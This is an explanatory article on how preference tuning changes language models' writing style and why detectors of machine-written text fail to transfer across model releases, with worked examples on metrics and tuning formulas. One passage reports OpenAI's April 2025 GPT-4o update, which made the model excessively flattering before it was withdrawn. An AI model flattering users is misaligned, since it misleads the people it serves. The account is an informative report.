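# Why detectors of machine-written text lose accuracy as preference tuning changes how models write

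## What detectors measure and what preference tuning is

A detector of machine-written text is a program that estimates whether a passage was written by a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Journals, universities and conferences use detectors to decide how to treat a piece of writing. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) describes a leading computer science conference that ran a commercial detector on every submission to one of its tracks in 2026. The conference rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the track, without review.

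Most detectors depend on some difference between how people and models write, and developers keep changing how models write. Once a model can produce text, its developers usually train it further on judgements about which answers are better. This step, called preference tuning, changes the model's style, so a detector built beforehand may miss most of what the model writes afterwards.

### How a model chooses words

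A language model works in tokens, which are chunks of text. Many are whole words and others are fragments. The model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "The study found that". A model might give 8% to "participants" as the next token, 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", and spread the rest over thousands of others.

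Always picking the most probable token produces dull, repetitive text. Drawing tokens strictly in proportion to their probabilities makes text incoherent, because the thousands of unlikely tokens have enough combined probability that one is soon drawn. Operators therefore adjust the probabilities before the draw with a setting called temperature. Each probability is raised to the power of one divided by the temperature, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. In Barolo's example, "participants" is 2.7 times as probable as "students" before any adjustment. A temperature of 0.5 makes it 7.1 times as probable, and a temperature of 2 makes it only 1.6 times as probable.

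Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. In bits, it is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. If the four words above were the only options, their entropy would be 1.92 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four equally likely words. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would reduce it to 1.73 bits. If the sentence began "The study found that, on the other", "hand" would have nearly all the probability, so there would be little choice of words and the entropy would be close to zero.

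According to the survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), machine text tends to have lower entropy than human text and lower perplexity, which is a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. The survey's comparison uses the generating model's probabilities, which someone checking a suspicious essay rarely has.

### From base model to chatbot

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of existing text, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the actual next token. The resulting base model continues text in whatever way seems to fit, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

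The next stage is instruction training, in which developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to produce the answers. *Instella* (2025), which describes a small open model of the same name and its training recipe, reports three passes over 2.3 million such pairs. After this stage the model responds to requests in the expected form.

Preference tuning then works from comparisons between answers. In *Large Language Models*, Türkoğlu (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the version that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers that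 scored well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model and without the language model writing new answers during training. It takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point.

Both procedures use far less computation than the original training. In the figures Türkoğlu takes from Ouyang and colleagues, the original training of GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total arithmetic), instruction training 4.9 and RLHF 60. This additional computation, under 2% of the original, changed the output a great deal. Raters preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. There were about 40 raters, mostly English speakers. The totals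 leave out their pay, but a company could plausibly repeat both procedures for each release.

Neither procedure directly rewards an answer for resembling human writing. Raters pick the answer they would rather receive, and people may well like answers that hardly anyone would write. There is therefore no reason to assume that preference tuning makes a model's prose more or less like human writing.

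Current practice also does not always follow three separate stages. Developers typically combine instruction training, DPO and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that for models meant for reasoning or for acting as agents, developers often skip preference tuning and go straight to reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Two successive releases from one company can therefore differ in several ways, and a change in style between them may not come from preference tuning.

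### Three ways to detect machine text

A likelihood detector runs a passage through a language model and scores how predictable the words are, on the expectation that machine text is more predictable than human text. It needs no labelled examples. The scoring model is often a substitute for the model suspected of writing the passage because, as *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) points out, vendors of proprietary models do not always give access to token probabilities.

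A trained classifier is a model that learns from passages labelled "human" or "machine", using whatever happens to separate the two groups. Even a simple classifier can work well. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on the data from several published tests, and it matched or beat most of the specialised detectors published with those tests.

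A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model's operator adds to the model's word choices and can later test for with a key. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, distinguish watermarks from the other methods because watermarks need the operator's cooperation, whereas likelihood detectors and classifiers can be used on text from any source.

### Scores, thresholds and a misleading average

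Likelihood detectors and classifiers both give each text a score and label it machine-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that score above the threshold, and the true positive rate is the share of machine texts that do. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Researchers usually fix the false positive rate first, often at 1%, because a false positive means wrongly accusing a person. They need only human texts to set the threshold. Nakajima and Mizuno, for example, scored scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT that no detector had seen in training, and set each detector's threshold so that 1% of the abstracts scored above it. Researchers then measure the true positive rate at that threshold.

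Even a 1% false positive rate can make most of a detector's flags wrong if it catches few machine-written texts. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 manuscripts, of which a model wrote 1,000. The detector wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 manuscripts written by people. If it catches 99% of the machine-written ones, it also flags 990 correctly. But if it catches only 4%, it flags just 40 correctly, and more than two thirds of its flags are wrong.

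Many papers instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives an AUROC of 1/2, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to how a detector performs once a threshold is set. The invented scores below, for 100 human and 100 machine texts, show how much AUROC and performance at a threshold can differ.

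| Score | Human texts | Machine texts | False positive rate with the threshold at the bottom of this band | True positive rate at the same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 80–89 | 4 | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 60–79 | 0 | 98 | 5% | 100% |
| 0–59 | 95 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The machine text scores higher than the human one in 9,506.5 of the 10,000 possible pairs, counting a tie within a band as half, so the AUROC is a high 0.95. But five of the human texts score above nearly all the machine texts. For the detector to flag only one of these five, the threshold has to be 90, and at that threshold it catches one machine text in a hundred.

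Real detectors can also have a high AUROC yet catch almost no machine-written text at a low false positive rate. David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, tested Binoculars, a well-regarded likelihood detector that compares the predictions of two related language models. On news articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o, its AUROC was 97%, but it caught only 1% of them at a 1% false positive rate. On academic text by the later GPT-4.1, the figures were 93% and 0%. Classifiers can fail the same way. One that Shen and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on another had an AUROC of 92.0% but caught only 4.2% of the machine-written text. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) attributes the problem to how AUROC is averaged, which gives equal weight to every false positive rate, including those too high for practical use.

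The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate also has a weakness, because its threshold depends on very few human texts. Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, argue for it as the standard measure after finding that a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 caught under 20% of machine-written texts. They used 500 human texts per task, so the five highest-scoring ones set each threshold, and a few unusual documents could noticeably change the result.

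A threshold can also stop working when the texts change. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained a classifier on answers by people and by ChatGPT, then tested it on different questions, with machine answers from another model. It still ranked the texts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.876, but its accuracy was only 57%, close to chance. The average score for human answers had risen to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the old threshold flagged most of them. Resetting the threshold could recover much of the lost accuracy. It would not help the detector in the table, because its user already has the best threshold that the 1% limit allows.

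### Two explanations for a missed text

Suppose a detector caught nearly everything an older model wrote but catches almost nothing from its successor, at the same false positive rate. One explanation is convergence, meaning that the new model writes so much like people that there is little left to detect. If machine and human texts followed exactly the same distribution, no detector of style could do better than guessing. The other explanation is failed transfer, meaning that the new model's writing is still quite unlike human writing, but in new ways that the detector does not respond to.

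Failed transfer and convergence look identical to the user because in both cases the detector labels machine text as human. Building a new detector makes sense under failed transfer but would waste time under convergence. In that case, an institution that needs to know where a text came from would have to use something other than style.

Training a fresh classifier on a new model's own output helps to show whether the model's text has converged with human writing. If the classifier detects texts it has not seen at a low false positive rate, a usable difference remains. Nakajima and Mizuno ran this comparison on scientific abstracts that 23 model versions had rewritten. Classifiers trained on the version they were judging caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. One trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of the rewrites by a newer Meta model, Muse-Glimmer.

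David's results show the same pattern. A RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-4o's academic text caught 100% of it at a 1% false positive rate, while Binoculars caught none, so the text was easy to tell from human writing by some sign that Binoculars doesn't measure. This result conflicts with part of David's interpretation in the thesis, which is that the collapse of Binoculars is consistent with newer models producing text that is statistically closer to human writing. The text may be closer only on the one quantity that Binoculars computes.

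A failed retraining is much weaker evidence than a successful one. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes detectors for mathematical writing that caught 27.4% of proofs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at a very strict false positive rate of 0.005%. Retraining with some of Astra's text raised this to 64.5%, so part of the original loss was failed transfer. The retrained detectors may have missed the remaining third of proofs because of convergence, or because the researchers could afford to generate only 269 passages by Astra for the retraining. More data would help to distinguish between these explanations.

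Comparisons between models also have to use the same kind of text. Perrone and Romano found that Fast-DetectGPT, another likelihood detector, caught 91.2% of passages that models wrote from scratch but only 30.8% of human passages that the same models had rewritten. A test that compares an old model's essays with a new model's edits of human drafts will therefore show a large drop in the detection rate that neither model's training caused.

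Even when a detector clearly works on one model release and fails on another, the cause is uncertain, because the releases may differ in their original training data, the example answers they were trained on and their reinforcement learning. To attribute the failure to preference tuning, researchers need to test the detector on the same model before and after tuning, with the same prompts and the same false positive rate.

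## How preference tuning changes the way a model writes

Preference tuning aims for a high reward and little drift from the earlier model, and researchers combine these aims into a single objective. The solution to that objective describes how an ideally tuned model would write. It shows why tuning can make a few phrasings far more common than in human text, and why different phrasings may become common in the next release.

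### What an ideally tuned model would write

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of an answer $y$ before preference tuning, $\pi(y)$ its probability afterwards, and $r(y)$ its reward, meaning the reward model's score. RLHF looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

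The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned probabilities have moved from the original ones and is zero only if the two are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without this penalty, the best strategy would be to give all the probability to the highest-scoring answer.

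With the penalty, the best probabilities are

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes them sum to one. To check this, solve the formula for $r(y)$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is at its highest, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, derives the same solution, so the formula describes the target of both main methods of preference tuning.

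Suppose a model can complete "The study..." in three ways. The table gives invented rewards for two releases that start from the same model, with $\beta=0.5$.

| Phrasing | Probability before tuning | Reward, first release | Probability, first release | Reward, second release | Probability, second release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "shows" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.03 |
| "suggests" | 0.30 | 1 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.89 |
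| "highlights" | 0.20 | 2 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.49 | | 0.86 | | 0.58 |

For the first release, the formula multiplies 0.50 by 1, 0.30 by $e^2\approx7.4$ and 0.20 by $e^4\approx54.6$. Dividing the products, 0.50, 2.22 and 10.92, by their sum gives the tuned probabilities. "Highlights", the rarest phrasing before tuning, becomes the most common, and entropy falls by more than 40%. The penalty keeps "highlights" from getting all the probability. Always writing it would score 1.20 on the objective, compared with 1.31 for the tuned mixture and 0.70 for the model before tuning.

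Tuning can also raise entropy. If $\beta$ were 2, the first release's probabilities would be 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35, and entropy would rise slightly to 1.58 bits, because the reward would have a weaker effect and would only make the rare phrasing about as likely as the others. Whether tuning narrows a model's choice of words therefore depends on how strongly the reward acts and which phrasings it makes more likely.

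### A different reward produces a different style

The second release differs from the first only in that the rewards for "suggests" and "highlights" are swapped. This could happen if the company hired different raters or gave them new instructions. The model's usual phrasing then changes from "highlights" to "suggests".

Suppose people use the three phrasings in the same proportions as the model did before tuning, and a crude detector flags every sentence containing "highlights". It catches 80% of the first release's sentences and wrongly flags 20% of human ones. It catches only 8% of the second release's sentences, so it flags human sentences at a higher rate than that release's.

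The original detector fails on the second release even though that release is still about as far from human writing as the first. A detector that looked for "suggests" would flag 89% of the second release's sentences and 30% of human ones, a gap of 59 percentage points. The original detector's gap on the first release was 60 points. A real passage contains hundreds of such choices, so a detector that combines them can be far more accurate than one that looks at a single word.

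When two releases are tuned from the same starting model, the starting probabilities cancel out. The ratio of an answer's probability in the second release to its probability in the first is proportional to $\exp((r_2(y)-r_1(y))/\beta)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the first and second releases. Predicting the second release's style from the starting model and the first release would therefore still require knowing how the reward changed, which companies rarely publish.

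### Raters' taste for typical text

The reward in the example favours the rarest phrasing, but raters may also favour the most common one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. They tested this on HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired answers to the same request that had the same correctness rating, which gave 6,874 pairs, and computed each answer's probability under a large base model. The more probable answers tended to have higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated strength of the bias, $\alpha$, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

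Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear answer may well be more probable too. Part of the measured effect could therefore be a preference for good writing. Either way, a reward model that learns from such ratings will give higher scores to typical text.

Zhang and colleagues write the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus $\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$. Putting this into the formula for the tuned model gives

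$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Among equally useful answers, only the first factor matters, and it has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of $1/\gamma$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 0.5, $\gamma$ would be 2. The three phrasings would then have probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and entropy would fall from 1.49 to 1.23 bits. The measured values of $\alpha$ do not give $\gamma$ directly, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

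Entropy falls both in this case and in the first release, but which phrasing becomes more common differs, and that matters for likelihood detectors. Typicality bias increases the use of phrasing that the starting model already produced often, while a reward for something unusual makes a formerly rare phrasing common.

### Grammar and vocabulary before and after tuning

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared the grammar of text written by base and tuned models. They took 12,000 English texts from six genres, including academic articles, news, fiction and film scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, asked it to write 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author had written next. This kept topic and genre similar. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, each size in a base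 version and a tuned version called "Instruct". All six models produced usable output for 8,290 of the texts.

The researchers counted 66 features of grammar and rhetoric, using a scheme by the linguist Douglas Biber. The tuned models wrote two to five times as many present participial clauses as people did. GPT-4o, for example, wrote "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". The tuned models also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". GPT-4o used the passive without a named agent about half as often as people did. On all these features, the Llama base models were closer to human rates than the tuned models were.

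Vocabulary changed in the same way. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry", which appeared in 23% of its texts, at 155 times. The larger tuned Llama model used "unease" 63 times as often as people and "palpable" 47 times as often. The base models' most overused words were mostly names and other words tied to particular texts. The smaller base model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one document. A detector could use "tapestry" as a sign of GPT-4o in many kinds of text, but it could not identify Llama by a name repeated mostly in one document.

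Tuning also made the text easier to tell from human writing, at least for Llama 3. Reinhart and colleagues trained a separate classifier on these features for each model. A simple classifier, which adds up evidence from each feature separately, was about 75% accurate on text by the Llama base models. On the tuned models, it did about as well as a more complex classifier that typically reached 93–98%.

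Preference tuning moved different models in different directions. Both versions of GPT-4o joined clauses with words like "and" less often than people did, while all the Llama models did so more often. GPT-4o also used words like "barely" and "nearly" more than people did, and Llama used them less. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the six models, or a person, had written a text. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its errors confused the larger and smaller versions of the same model, so style evidently depended more on how a model was trained than on its size.

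*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar noun-heavy style. Essays written with language models contained 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when asked for minimal edits to a human essay, the models cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. Because the study compares models with people, it shows that the style persists but not which stage of training produces it.

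### Whether raters cause the overused words

Typicality bias does not easily explain the frequent use of words like "tapestry". Sharpening a base model's output distribution makes its most probable words more common, but "tapestry" is rare in most contexts. Either the reward favoured such words or another part of the training made them more common.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether human feedback leads models to overuse certain words. They gave the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to a small Llama 3.2 base model and to its tuned version, and each model wrote the rest, producing more than two million words. The tuned model used "underscore" as a verb 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million, an increase of more than 8,000%, although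 0.6 per million is only about one occurrence in a collection of this size.

814 words were significantly more common in the tuned model's text than in the base model's. The tuned model also used 813 of them more often than the human authors did in the real second halves of the abstracts, so tuning had moved its vocabulary away from theirs. A few of the words reflect topic more than style. "Radar", for example, is among them because several abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model stayed on the subject.

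Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer texts with these words. From many abstracts written by the tuned model, they selected 30 pairs with the same content and similar length, in which one version had many of the words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters. After excluding careless responses, they had 4,039 judgements, of which 52.4% favoured the version with more of the words.

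Chance could easily produce a preference this small, although the paper reports it as highly significant. The main test treats all 4,039 judgements as independent, even though each person judged up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for repeated judgements by the same people, but it tests whether the preference rate differs from zero when it should test against 50%. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the observed 52.4% only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split.

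When the word-heavy version contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to participants as a sign of machine text, as "delve" has. The raters whose judgements shaped Llama may not have made that association, because they worked before it became widely known.

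A real preference of this size, though too small for any one rater to notice, could still change the model's vocabulary a great deal if training came close to the ideal solution. A standard assumption in training reward models is that a rater picks answer $a$ over answer $b$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))})$. A preference of 52.4% then corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.096. With $\beta=0.5$, the tuning formula would multiply the odds of the favoured version by 1.2. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used $\beta=0.05$ in its experiments, which would multiply the odds by 6.8.

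Juzek and Ward attribute the change in vocabulary to human feedback, partly because nobody has shown that instruction training causes overuse. Reinhart and colleagues attribute their changes to "instruction tuning", a term they use for everything that separates Meta's tuned models from its base models. Neither comparison includes a version of Llama that had undergone instruction training but not preference tuning, so neither shows which stage caused the changes. Instruction training is a plausible cause because developers often use answers written by other chatbots as training examples, and the model may pick up those chatbots' vocabulary.

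In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, Xu and Zubiaga (2025) generated text with an early Llama model at three stages: as a base model, after instruction training and after RLHF. The RLHF versions tended to write longer, more detailed and more structured answers, with more repetition. Because the study included the intermediate, instruction-trained version, its results show that preference tuning itself can make answers longer. It remains unclear where models' use of words such as "tapestry" comes from.

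### Less variety between answers

The best evidence about separate stages of training concerns variety, meaning how much a model's answers to the same request differ. In the main early study, Kirk and colleagues trained a Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, first on example summaries and then with RLHF, and generated 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at each stage. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but to a lesser extent. Logical variety, measured by how often texts contradict one another, did not change meaningfully.

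The researchers also used the reward model without changing the language model. For each post, they generated 16 summaries with the earlier model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Across different posts, the summaries chosen this way were at least as varied on the measures of wording and meaning as the earlier model's unselected summaries. The reward model alone did not make the summaries converge on one style, so the reinforcement learning must have contributed.

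When Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty, summaries of the same post became less varied, which does not fit the tuning formula well. According to the formula, a large enough penalty should keep the model close to its starting point and preserve its original variety. Either the penalties they tried were too small or the training algorithm did not reach the ideal solution. The formula helps explain why tuning changes style, but it does not reliably predict how much.

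Later studies followed modern models through each stage and found that instruction training often removes more variety than preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured variety in poems by Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters whose developers published a version from every stage. On a scale where 100% means the poems have nothing in common, the base model scored 45.4%. Instruction training lowered the score by about 25 points, to 20.8%, and DPO lowered it by another 10, to 10.8%.

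*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) makes a more detailed comparison, using versions of Olmo 3, another open model, that its developers trained from one base model with seven billion parameters. The "Think" version learned from about 2.3 million examples by two other reasoning models to reason step by step before answering. The "Instruct" version answers directly. Its instruction training began from the partly trained Think model and used a broader mixture of sources. Other versions skipped instruction training and DPO, going straight to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety of meaning among 16 answers to the same prompt, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

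| Version of Olmo 3 | Instruction training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO reduced variety by 23 points in Instruct but by only 4 in Think, which already had little variety before DPO. The effect of preference tuning therefore depends on the training that came before it. A study that tested only one of these versions could conclude that DPO has a large effect on variety or almost none.

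On a story-writing task, the Think model's stories became more alike in meaning but more varied in wording. Its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Part of the rise may be due to temperature. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 throughout, but the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, and base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures. Tuning also greatly improved the stories' quality as measured by an automatic judge, which preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

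Zhang and colleagues asked a model several times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," and printed three of the results. All three continued "Elara vanished. Her side of the bed was cold" and then differed in details, such as whether there was a note on the fridge.

Variety between answers is also different from entropy at each word. A model could use the same plot in every answer and still have many ways to phrase each sentence. Watermarks depend on the entropy at each word, so these results do not show how much of it remains for a watermark after tuning.

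Users can recover some of the lost variety by changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each. With Tulu 3 after DPO, this kept the variety of poems at about 30%, compared with 10.8% for an ordinary request for one poem. The same model version can therefore write in noticeably different ways, and training a detector on its answers to ordinary requests may cover only the narrowest of them.

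### Changes that come from elsewhere in training

In the tuning formula, $\pi_0$ is usually the model after instruction training. If a company changes its instruction data, it changes $\pi_0$ and therefore the final model's style, even if the reward stays the same. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on examples can lower or raise a model's variety towards that of the examples, depending on the model and the data. In Olmo 3, the partly trained Think model had lost most of its variety, and training it on the broader Instruct examples restored a median of 40% of what it had lost.

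Reasoning training can change style through its examples and through reinforcement learning. Most of the loss of variety in Olmo 3's Think version came from the examples. To test whether reasoning before answering was responsible, Karouzos and colleagues made the model answer directly. Accuracy fell by up to 32%, but variety hardly recovered on any task. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had a smaller average effect on meaning, but it made the wording more uniform on nearly all tasks. This matters for detectors that rely on wording, because wording can change even when training involves no human judgements of style.

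Even the format of a request can reduce variety. Chat models receive each request inside a template whose markers show where the user's turn begins and ends. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that these templates make a model's answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at high temperatures. A comparison that gives a tuned model its template but a base model plain text therefore combines the effects of the template and training.

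How much new pretraining contributes is harder to judge. Every version of Olmo 3 in the comparison started from the same base model, and the two Llama models in each pair also shared one. This helps isolate the effect of later training, but it leaves out the effect of a new base model, which companies can introduce between major releases. A base model trained on more recent web pages may have learned from a large amount of text by earlier chatbots, so its style could differ from its predecessor's before any tuning begins.

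### Deliberate changes between releases

Companies also change a model's manner on purpose. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a standard model in ChatGPT. According to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update adjusted the model's "default personality" to make it feel more intuitive and effective. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering.

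In a longer account, OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". This is a real counterpart to the exchanged rewards in the worked example, because the company altered what the reward favoured and the model's tone changed enough for users to notice.

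The update also included changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI initially thought that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have caused the flattery. Since even the developer could only suggest a probable cause, outsiders are unlikely to be able to trace a change in style to one stage of training from the model's output alone.

OpenAI's account covers tone but includes no measurements of vocabulary or grammar, so the update's effect on detectors is unknown. The account does show that a model's name is a poor guide to its style, because "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to one model before the update, another for a few days, and then an earlier version again. OpenAI also tests candidate models on a small share of users before release, so two people using ChatGPT on the same day may receive text from different models. After withdrawing the update, the company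 said it would give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves, which would let the style vary even between users of the same version.

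## Detectors that score how predictable a text is

Likelihood detectors rely on language models choosing probable words more consistently than people do. The simplest detector directly measures how probable a passage's words are. Three later methods, published between January 2023 and January 2024, compare each passage with a baseline that accounts for its subject. Researchers have found that preference tuning can make a model's text score as either more or less machine-like.

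### Perplexity

A scoring model reads the passage and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. The less probable the token, the greater its surprise, defined as the negative logarithm of that probability. For a passage $x$ of $L$ tokens, the average surprise is the log-perplexity:

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x)=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$. Perplexity is the exponential of this number. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

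Suppose a passage has ten places where the scoring model gives "shows" a probability of 0.50, "suggests" 0.30 and "highlights" 0.20. With natural logarithms, the words' surprises are 0.693, 1.204 and 1.609. If the writer used "shows" seven times, "suggests" twice and "highlights" once, the total surprise is 8.87, the average is 0.887 and the perplexity is 2.43. A writer who used the words five, three and two times, in line with the model's probabilities, would have an average of 1.030 and a perplexity of 2.80. The first passage is more predictable, so a perplexity detector would rate it as more likely to be machine-written.

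In real samples, the scores of human and machine text overlap heavily. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) used GPT-2 to score 200 samples from a public collection and reports an average perplexity of 40.0 for human text and 30.2 for machine text. The standard deviations were 19.3 and 12.2, both larger than the gap between the averages.

Much of that spread comes from subject matter, since a passage about an unusual topic is hard to predict whether a person or a model wrote it. A better detector would measure how predictable a passage is compared with other texts of its kind.

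### DetectGPT

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, used altered copies of the passage as the baseline. They reasoned that a model's own text lies near a local peak of probability, so small changes to the wording usually make it less probable. Changes to human text may make it more or less probable. The score is

$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[\log p(\tilde{x})\right],$$

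where $\tilde{x}$ is an altered copy. To make one, the program hides random two-word stretches until it has covered 15% of the words, and T5, a model trained to fill gaps, writes replacements. The scoring model then computes the probability of the original and of about 100 copies. The program subtracts the copies' average log-probability from the original's and divides the difference by their standard deviation. A high result counts as evidence of machine writing.

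The main tests used five base models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, each continuing the first 30 tokens of a human text. When each model scored its own output, DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97 on news, 0.92 on Wikipedia passages and 0.97 on stories. Average log-probability alone reached 0.83, 0.82 and 0.95.

DetectGPT works best when the scoring model also wrote the text, which is rarely possible with a commercial chatbot. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, to score text from all five base models. DetectGPT's average AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.87, and from 0.99 to 0.85 on GPT-2's text. None of these models had undergone preference tuning, so a mismatch between the model that wrote the text and the model that scores it is enough to weaken the method.

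### Fast-DetectGPT

The method that Bao and colleagues proposed compares the actual tokens with alternatives at the same positions. It keeps the preceding words fixed, so the scoring model has to read the passage only once:

$$d(x)=\frac{\log p(x)-\tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}.$$

Here $\tilde{\mu}$ and $\tilde{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability when a sampling model draws a token independently at every position. The sampling model can be the scoring model or a different one. The calculation took 233 seconds on news text from the five base models, while DetectGPT took 79,113 seconds.

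The ten-choice passage above has a log-probability of −8.87. When one model does both jobs, random draws would average −10.30 with a standard deviation of 1.15, so the score is $(-8.87+10.30)/1.15\approx1.2$. Short texts are harder to classify because the difference from the average grows with length faster than the standard deviation does. A passage with a hundred choices in the same proportions would score 3.9.

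Bao and colleagues found that human passages typically scored near 0 and machine passages near 3. Text sampled strictly from the scoring model's own probabilities would average 0, so a score of 3 means the text contains likely words more often than such sampling would produce.

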